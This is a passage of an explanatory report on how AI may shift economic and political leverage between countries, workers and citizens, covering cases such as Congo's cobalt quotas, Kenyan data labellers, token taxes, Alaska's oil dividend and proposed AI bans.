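In the model, a country gains more if AI can affect many of its jobs, if it has the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use AI, and if it has access to the technology. The main estimates assume that every country has full access. If export restrictions or a shortage of chips halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China, their GDP gains would be about 1 percentage point smaller. Better schools, internet connections and laws would narrow the gap with richer countries but not close it.

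In these estimates, every group gains, but richer countries gain more. By the end of the decade, output in low-income countries relative to American output would be about 2.6% lower than without AI. This change is small compared with the existing gap, since the average American produces dozens of times as much as the average person in a low-income country.

Poorer countries can lose outright in Korinek and Stiglitz's model but not in the IMF model by Cerutti and colleagues. This is mainly because Korinek and Stiglitz assume that AI replaces labour in production, whereas Cerutti and colleagues assume that it makes each part of the economy more productive and leave out unemployment. Poorer exporters do face one disadvantage in the IMF model, because rich countries' currencies lose some value against theirs, after adjusting for prices, which makes rich countries' exports more competitive.

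The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is more worried about inequality between countries but more optimistic about growth. Its *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) estimates that AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. If that lasted ten years, output would be about 22% higher, compared with 3–3.5% for emerging Asia and China in the IMF's more optimistic case. The gap between these estimates is a reason not to rely much on either.

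UNDP's argument about inequality doesn't depend on the growth figure. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) describes two gaps between countries in Asia and the Pacific. Richer countries can use AI sooner and better, and they have more money than countries such as Vietnam and the Philippines to retrain workers who lose their jobs. UNDP adds that women's jobs in the region are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's. Women in South Asia are also up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone, so some of the people most at risk from AI are also among the least able to use it.

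AI can affect a smaller share of jobs in low-income countries. The IMF paper puts the share at up to 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure and finds that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, against 0.4% in low-income ones. A farmer in Malawi won't lose work to a chatbot soon, but may not gain much from one either. Exposure is higher than these averages in countries that specialise in exposed work, such as the Philippines. Low exposure also doesn't protect a country from falling export prices. If robots make shirts cheaply in Texas, the price of shirts from Bangladesh will fall even if no factory in Bangladesh has a robot.

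### Advice and teaching

AI can give people in poorer countries services that few of them could afford before, such as business consulting or private tutoring. Two experiments have tested this.

Nicholas Otis and co-authors studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. They gave some an AI adviser on WhatsApp that used OpenAI's GPT-4, and the others a standard business guide. On average the adviser made no difference, but it widened the gap between strong and weak businesses. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with the adviser, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

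Judging by the chat records, one reason may be that the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. An AI adviser can suggest ten plausible ideas, but someone still has to recognise the bad ones, and a business with no savings can't afford many mistakes. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4, but the owner would still have no savings to cover losses when the advice is wrong.

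In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which secondary school pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, based on GPT-4, under a teacher's guidance. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to pupils outside the programme, which would move an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The researchers describe the overall gain as equal to 1.5–2 years of ordinary schooling, partly because pupils there normally learn little in a year.

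The comparison group got no extra lessons, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from more time with a teacher. Girls and pupils who already had good marks gained most. In both countries, AI helped people who were already doing well more than it helped those who were struggling, though in Nigeria weaker pupils gained too.

Better education gives people more jobs to choose from and gives their country more to offer than cheap labour. But if AI tutors teach good English in fifty countries at once, each country will earn less from that skill. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay is lower where more workers list AI skills, and a similar effect might occur between countries.

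### Open-weight models as an outside option

Both experiments relied on a model that OpenAI could withdraw or make more expensive. An open-weight model gives a country an alternative, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it.

Suppose the best commercial model would be worth 100 a year to a health ministry. If there were no alternative, the company selling it could charge nearly 100. Now suppose an open-weight model would be worth 80 and cost 30 to run, giving the ministry a net benefit of 50. The company then can't charge more than 50, even if the ministry never uses the open model.

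The open model also makes it less dangerous to depend on the company. If the ministry pays 40 for the commercial model, it gains 60 a year. If it then lost access, it would lose all 60 without an alternative, but only 10 if it could switch to the open model. The danger Carvalho warns of, that AI companies could bring a country to a halt by cutting it off, is therefore much less serious for a country that can run a nearly equal model itself.

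Cerutti and colleagues see some hope for poorer countries in DeepSeek, the Chinese company that reportedly needed less computing power than its rivals to build an advanced model. They compare this with M-Pesa, which helped Kenyans get around a shortage of banks by letting them send and save money by phone. Kenyans still needed phones and a network to use it.

Countries that use open-weight models still depend on others in three ways:

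- **Chips.** American companies design most advanced AI chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of them. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on how many such chips most countries could buy. It dropped the plan in May, but it could impose limits again.
- **Electricity.** About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. A government can rent computers abroad instead, but the foreign owner or its government could then cut off access.
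- **New versions.** A developer can stop releasing them. If the tasks that leading models can complete keep doubling in length every four months, a country that keeps the same model for a year will fall behind by a factor of eight.

A country can respond by stockpiling chips, sharing a data centre with its neighbours, using models from both China and the United States, or training specialists to adapt open models to local languages. Schellekens warns that weak regulation can leave countries dependent on foreign systems they can't audit. Open weights make auditing easier because local experts can test the model thoroughly, although they usually can't see its training data.

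An outside option that helps a government may not help its citizens. A ministry can use an open model to answer patients' questions or to read its critics' messages. Citizens gain more if they can use such models too, for example to check whether the local council spent the school budget on the school.

### Congo's cobalt and other minerals

The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about 70% of the world's cobalt, most of which goes into batteries. In February 2025, when the price was very low, the government stopped all cobalt exports. In October it replaced the ban with quotas, which limit exports to 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, about 44% of what the country produced in 2024. By the end of 2025 the price had risen by a factor of roughly 2.3, enough for Congo to earn about as much as before while selling 44% as much and keeping more cobalt for later.

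Congo's cobalt quotas worked like a strike because buyers had few other suppliers in the short run. Congo's government could act alone, whereas a country with 10% of the market would mostly have lost customers to other producers. But high prices encourage buyers to find alternatives, just as repeated strikes encourage employers to automate. Indonesia is producing more cobalt, and many electric cars already use batteries without it.

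Cobalt also gives Congo little power over AI companies, since data centres need only small amounts of it. They need far more copper, which Congo also exports, but so do Chile, Peru and many others. Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to have very different effects on different minerals. A country will gain most if AI increases demand for what it sells and doesn't help buyers find a substitute or a new deposit elsewhere. The American company KoBold Metals already uses AI to search for minerals in Zambia. This may make Zambia richer, but the same methods could find copper in competing countries.

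Some governments also try to keep more of the work at home. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies, most of them Chinese, then built smelters there. The ban succeeded because Indonesia had so much of the ore. A highly automated smelter brings fewer jobs, so a government may have to insist on taxes or part-ownership to benefit much from it.

Many Congolese may have lost from the export ban even if the state eventually gained. More than 100,000 people in the country dig cobalt by hand, and when exports stopped, traders had less reason to buy from them. Families that dig for a living can't wait months to sell, as large mining companies can by storing their cobalt and relying on copper sales. The state collects royalties on exports, but whether that money reaches clinics and schools depends on politics, as it does in countries that rely on oil.

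AI could help governments negotiate better contracts for their minerals. A small mining ministry may have only a few lawyers to check a 400-page agreement written by a multinational's legal team. AI could find a clause that lets the company sell ore cheaply to its own subsidiary in a tax haven, and estimate what the clause would cost the country. The company can use AI too, but it already had good lawyers, so the ministry probably gains more. This helps only if officials want a better deal for the country, since an official who has taken a bribe may knowingly accept the clause.

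### Data centres and customers

A country that hosts a company's data centre can ask for taxes, jobs, better power lines or cheap computing for its universities. As with taxes on AI profits, how much it gets depends on where else the company could build. If many places have land and power to spare, competition between them gives nearly all the benefit to the company.

Even India, with its enormous market, offers generous terms. Google announced in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI centre in Visakhapatnam. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they provide to customers abroad from Indian data centres. The government presumably expects construction, electricity sales and local suppliers to make up for the lost tax. But a large data centre may need only a few hundred permanent staff, so it can't replace an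 outsourcing industry that employs millions.

Once a company has built something expensive that it can't move, the host government can demand more, as oil states did in the 1970s. This creates a commitment problem, because a company that expects higher taxes later won't build, or will insist on a contract that fixes its taxes for decades and sends disputes to a foreign tribunal.

A data centre gives its host country less bargaining power than an oilfield does. Suppose a company spends 30% of its investment on buildings and power lines and 70% on chips. The government could raise taxes after the centre opens, but the chips will be out of date in about five years, and the company can install their replacements in another country. The host can expect a better deal when electricity is scarce everywhere, as long as it has some to spare. If it doesn't, the data centre may take power that homes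 and factories need. To benefit its citizens, the government could require the company to pay for more new generating capacity than the centre uses.

Customers can give a country more lasting leverage than sites, because a company that wants to reach Nigerians has to deal with Nigeria's government. In 2024 Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of Nigerians' data. Meta said in court papers that it might have to close Facebook and Instagram in the country, but it kept both running. Small countries don't have Nigeria's more than 200 million people, but they could gain similar leverage by adopting common rules on data and taxes, if none of them weakened those rules to attract investment.

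A foreign government can also take a company's side. In April 2025, during trade talks with the United States, India scrapped its 6% tax on online advertising sold by foreign companies. The United States had objected to such taxes and had leverage as a buyer of India's exports, even though access to the Indian market gave India leverage over Google and Meta.

### Kenya's data workers

People in poorer countries also do some of the work that makes AI possible. They label images, rate chatbots' answers and look through violent or sexual material so that models can learn to avoid it. A 2023 investigation found that some Kenyan data labellers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

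AI developers need this work, yet the people who do it have little bargaining power. A few large companies hire from a worldwide pool of workers, many of whom have no better job available. Workers on online platforms may never meet their colleagues or a human manager, which makes organising hard. The rating organisation Fairwork assessed 16 such platforms and found that none met its basic standards for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation.

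Workers' bargaining power depends most on how easily the employer can move the work. Suppose a client pays $100,000 a month for a team in Nairobi and could move the work to Accra for a one-time cost of $60,000. If the Nairobi team wins a 10% raise, and a team in Accra would work for the old rate, the client would recover the cost of moving in six months. Workers who know this may never ask for the raise. A data-labelling project can move in weeks, whereas a mine can't move at all and Samsung would need years to replace its chip factories and the people who run them.

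Kenyan moderators who reviewed posts for Facebook have tested whether the courts could give them bargaining power that the labour market doesn't. In 2023 more than 180 of them sued Meta and its contractor Sama, after Sama stopped doing this work and dismissed them. Many have been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression or anxiety. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company and not the moderators' employer. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the case could go ahead. Meta had meanwhile moved the work to other contractors, including one in Ghana.

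If the moderators win, clients may have to pay for safe conditions wherever their contractors operate in Kenya. But clients could also send the work to other countries, so workers would be better protected if Ghana, Uganda and the Philippines had similar rules. Moderators and data labellers have formed their own organisations, and an alliance across borders would address the risk of relocation more directly than a union in one city.

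The Kenyan government wants the industry to grow because it brings in foreign currency and employs some of the country's many jobless graduates. In late 2024 President William Ruto supported changing the law to protect outsourcing clients from lawsuits like the moderators'. Such a law could bring more jobs to Kenya and more revenue to the state, but it would do so by taking away one of the few ways Kenyan workers can pressure the foreign companies they work for.

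## Rights and ownership that could outlast the loss of leverage

People who expect to lose leverage have good reason to use it now, but they have to decide what to ask for. Suppose a union can win either a raise of 10 a year for the five years until the employer no longer needs its members, or a payment of 4 a year that the employer promises to make for thirty years. The raise is worth 50. The payment is worth 120 if the employer keeps its promise and 20 if it stops after five years, so the promise is the better choice if the employer is more than 30% likely to keep it.

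Because of the commitment problem, that chance depends on how much it would cost to break the promise later. Suppose a government could save 10 a year by ending a payment to its citizens. The table gives hypothetical costs of ending it.

| What ending the payment would cost the government | If it needs citizens' work | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and lost taxes | 12 | 0 |
| Lost votes | 6 | 6 |
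| Judges and officials who refuse to cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 9 |

The government keeps paying in the first case and stops in the second, where the costs fall short by only 1. Terms can therefore outlast people's economic leverage if voters, courts or someone else can still make breaking them costly enough.

### Taxes on AI

*Position* argues for a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe $0.10 to the government of the customer's country. Kenya could therefore tax Kenyans' use of a model that runs in Texas.

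AI companies could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than they sold. The company that runs the computers would therefore check the figures in up to three steps:

1. It compares the AI company's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it applies a standard charge based on average use of that kind of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil.
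3. If that fails too, the AI company must show auditors how its model produced the text.

Only the last step would work today, because researchers haven't yet solved the technical problems with the other two. AI companies are likely to resist that step to protect their trade secrets. Google also runs its models on its own computers, so it would in effect be checking itself.

Businesses could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model themselves, since nobody would bill them for tokens. *Position* suggests finding these businesses through an international register of advanced chips. AI companies might also move their headquarters to countries with lower taxes, although they would still owe the tax on sales to customers elsewhere. The United States or China might also retaliate against small countries that impose the tax, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over taxes on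 digital services. A group of countries with a large joint market, such as the European Union, would be harder to intimidate.

*Position* recommends that governments pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. It also suggests not charging the tax until AI profits are very large, to protect innovation. Governments could do both by passing a law now with a rate that rises later. Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill in August 2026 that takes this approach, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). While unemployment is 5% or less, major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would fund new jobs in areas such as construction and childcare.

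The unemployment rate may be a poor trigger for the bill's tax rates because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. It also doesn't measure pay. Azar and colleagues found lower pay in jobs exposed to AI but no detectable change in employment, and the tax rates wouldn't respond to that.

Unlike a tax on profits, a tax on tokens or revenue can raise money from companies that make no profit. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. New taxes on AI also seem popular. Ramzanali cites a poll, published by a campaign group, in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

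The token tax would do little to make workers harder to replace. It would apply only to final consumers, so a company that used AI instead of accountants would pay nothing extra. A tax on automation itself would affect the company's decision to replace them. In the earlier example from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a tax of 31.5 per automated task would make each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, and it would automate 35% of its tasks instead of 66.5%. A basic income would support the displaced workers but leave the firm's incentive to automate unchanged.

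Governments will probably want to tax AI whether or not they need workers, because they will need the revenue. It is harder to make them spend it on people who have lost their leverage. An automation tax helps a little, since it keeps more people in jobs where they can still strike.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has been paying its residents a dividend from its oil wealth for more than 40 years. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund, which saves and invests part of the state's mineral revenue. The fund was worth $83 billion in 2025 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). The constitution forbids politicians to spend the principal, but they can spend the investment earnings. Supporters of the dividend hoped that residents who received it would defend the fund.

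| Year | Dividend per person | How the state set it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | Legislators picked a round number |
| 1983–2015 | Varied | A formula in state law |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor vetoed about half of the expected $2,052 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislators decided; the old formula would have given about $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs | Legislators decided |

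The 2016 veto came during a budget crisis, when oil prices were low. One current and two former legislators sued and lost. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as infonews.ca reported. In 2018 the state also began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services, so a bigger dividend now leaves less money for schools.

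Alaska kept roughly $1.7 billion in 2025 by paying about 600,000 people a dividend of $1,000 instead of $3,800. It could have raised money with a state income tax, but it doesn't have one, and many residents want to keep it that way. A smaller dividend costs a poor family of four the same $11,200 as a rich one, so it suits people with high incomes much better than an income tax would.

Votes may still protect what is left of the dividend. Must Read Alaska's *Politicized?* reports that, over five years, payments were higher in election years. But five years include only two or three elections, and high oil prices helped pay for the large 2022 dividend. Bohrer reports that the dividend was only $992 in 2020, also an election year.

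Alaska's savings, which its constitution protects, have lasted for 50 years. The formula for paying residents was only in ordinary law, and lawmakers stopped following it when it became expensive. Alaskans lost nearly three-quarters of the payment due under the formula, even though they could vote and the state still needed their work. People with less leverage would want a constitution that protects the payment as well as the savings. Lawmakers would find it easier to keep to such a rule if it set the payment as a fixed share of the fund's value rather than a fixed sum, because the payment would then fall in bad years.

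### Public stakes in AI companies

Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give Americans half of the biggest AI companies through a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to citizens and spend money on needs such as housing. In a survey described in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% of respondents supported moving half of the companies' stock into such a fund.

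President Trump has also shown interest in a public stake in OpenAI, though there was still no legal mechanism for one in June (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). OpenAI has reportedly offered between 1% and 5% of its shares.

These proposals would pay very different amounts. Suppose a fund pays out 4% of its value each year to 340 million Americans. The full 5% of OpenAI, at its June valuation of $850 billion, would give each person $5 a year. Sanders puts the value of his fund at $7 trillion, which would give each person about $820. A payment of $12,000 a year would require a fund of about $100 trillion, so even a half stake in the biggest AI companies could support everyone only if those companies became far more valuable.

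An AI company can escape a tax more easily than it can escape public shareholders. If it moves abroad, it may owe less tax, but it still has the same shareholders. It can also stop paying a tax and leave the government to pursue the money, whereas someone would have to take away shares that the public already holds.

A public stake might also give a government mixed motives. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. If strict safety rules cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion on paper, and politicians might hesitate to pass such rules. The fund would also be far less diversified than Norway's, which holds shares in thousands of companies.

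Voters would be the main defenders of a public fund, as they are in Alaska. But a fund puts everyone's wealth in one place, so a government that no longer feared voters could take all of it with a single law.

### Owning shares

If people owned shares in AI companies directly, legislators couldn't cut their income in the yearly budget. Owners get paid whether or not anyone needs their work, so a shareholder could live well in an economy where AI did all the work. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run but the law would require people to own. The proposal mainly aims to make someone answerable for the harm AI does, but it would also keep AI-run businesses under human ownership.

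Most people own too few shares to live on. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares. A government could give people more shares, but poor people may have to sell theirs. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, though people in urgent need would lose a way to raise money.

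Property rights also depend on whoever controls the state. Suppose you own 1 of a company's 100 shares, and its managers issue another 100 to themselves for nothing. Your share of the profits falls from 1% to 0.5%. You can sue, but that only helps if a judge rules against the managers and the state enforces the ruling. In the 1970s, Western oil companies had contracts and the backing of powerful governments, and still lost their oilfields to the states that controlled the territory. Taking property from small shareholders with nothing to withhold would be much easier.

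Citizens might be safer if they owned the same kind of shares as powerful people. A government could cancel a special class of "citizen shares" without hurting anyone powerful. If senators, generals and company founders held identical shares, a law that weakened the shares' rights would hurt those people too, though the government could still exempt its allies.

### Keeping people necessary

A law that reserves certain jobs for people can preserve the power they need to defend that law. In the earlier example of a ruler with 100 units of soldiers and police, a law that let machines replace only 20 of them would leave the ruler still needing about half of the human units. A ruler who wanted to repeal the limit might need help from the soldiers whose leverage it protects. Similar rules could require people to count votes, decide court cases and approve arrests.

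Such rules work only if people can refuse. An official who approves 10,000 AI decisions a day can't check them, and a ruler can easily replace a single official who objects. Refusal becomes a serious threat only when large numbers of people can refuse and are protected against dismissal. War also endangers these rules, because generals facing a rival with a stronger automated army will ask for an exception, and a temporary exception may become permanent.

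In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine prefer building technologies that keep people economically useful. In their example from ancient warfare, a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots could dominate everyone else because bronze was scarce. When smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm much larger armies, and power spread more widely. Building technologies that keep people useful requires no promise from anyone, since people keep their leverage for as long as they are useful. But companies will choose AI that replaces workers whenever it is cheaper, unless taxes or laws change their incentives.

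### Bans and lawsuits

A ban on the most capable AI would also keep people's work necessary. In September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, proposed one in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would:

- ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity
- pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place
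- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad

The definition is broad enough that companies and the government would probably argue over whether it covers existing models. The ban would still let companies use weaker AI, which can already replace some workers. Other countries might develop the banned AI anyway, though the bill proposes international agreements and export controls to discourage them.

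*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, but if President Trump vetoed a ban, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

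Courts offer another route. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups quote the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. They argue that practices such as using AI to build better AI are unlawful under California's unfair competition law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on these claims when the groups filed the case.

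The plaintiffs don't need to be able to strike or threaten a revolt, because anyone with a plausible claim and a lawyer can make a large company answer in court. This power is useful to people whose work is losing its value, but it depends on the judge agreeing, officials enforcing the order and legislators leaving the law in place. The lawsuit and the bill show that citizens can still challenge AI companies, but neither has yet forced those companies to change anything.

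### Why the worry may be overdone

Groups sometimes keep what they have long after losing the power to demand it. Britain's kings and queens lost control of the government generations ago, but the royal family still lives in palaces and receives public money. Britons are used to the monarchy, many like it, and politicians would gain little by abolishing it. Constitutions can last for similar reasons. Officials obey the rules partly out of habit, and partly because each expects the others to obey and would get in trouble for being the only one who didn't. A president also has a reason to obey the courts, because ignoring them would encourage his successors to ignore the rules that protect him.

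Habit is less reliable when a great deal is at stake. Russia's royal family lost its property and then its lives after the revolution of 1917. Drago and Laine accept that institutions and cultures change slowly, but argue that incentives shape them in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that nearly all farming societies developed strict hierarchies, and that industrial societies later needed educated and fairly free people. This pattern spans centuries, so we can't use it to predict whether democratic habits would protect people for ten years or two hundred after AI took over most work.

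Powerful people also disagree with one another. Trump's resistance to government oversight of AI put him at odds in September with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who are themselves rivals. If two groups of AI owners each controlled 45% of whatever decides who governs, and the public controlled the other 10%, both groups would need the public's support and would offer something for it. A group that controlled 60% would need nobody else. Preventing a single company or faction from dominating AI could therefore protect ordinary people even if their own share of power is small.

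### The cost of supporting everyone

The most hopeful argument is that a very rich society could support everyone at little cost. The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year. The table shows the share of output needed to pay a basic income to all 340 million Americans, now and if output were ten times as large after inflation.

| Basic income per person | Share of today's output | Share of ten times today's output |
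|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 13% | 1.3% |
| $36,000 | 38% | 3.8% |
| $12,000, rising in line with output | 13% | 13% |

If economic output grew tenfold, payments of $144,000 a year for a family of four would take less than 4% of it. The $144,000 might still buy less housing than it does now, because land would be scarce.

But being able to afford the $12,000 doesn't give the owners of AI a reason to pay it. Refusing would still save them about $4 trillion a year, the same as today. Rich countries can easily afford to give 0.7% of their national income in foreign aid, the United Nations target, yet on average they give less than half of that. The people who would benefit can't vote in the countries that pay. Still, those countries give some aid, even though poor people abroad have almost no way to make them.

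Drago and Laine answer the abundance argument by saying that neither greed nor competition between countries has a natural stopping point. The strength of the competitive pressure depends on the size of the payments. Suppose a country invests half of its output and grows by 20% a year, and its growth rises in proportion to investment. If it also invested the 1.3% of output that would have gone to a basic income, its economy would be about 9% larger after 20 years. If it invested an extra 13% instead, its economy would be more than twice as large. A country could therefore keep paying a modest basic income without falling far behind its rivals, but it would be much harder to keep giving people a constant share of output.

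Abundance also reduces the leverage people need. Suppose that ending the basic income might cause unrest in which the owners would lose a year's output. With today's output, they would expect to save money by ending a $12,000 payment if they thought the chance of such unrest was below 13%. With ten times the output, they would expect to save money only if they thought it was below 1.3%. Even a weak threat might then protect a modest income, unless AI surveillance made unrest practically impossible. Such a threat wouldn't protect a payment that grew with the economy, because that payment would still take 13% of output.
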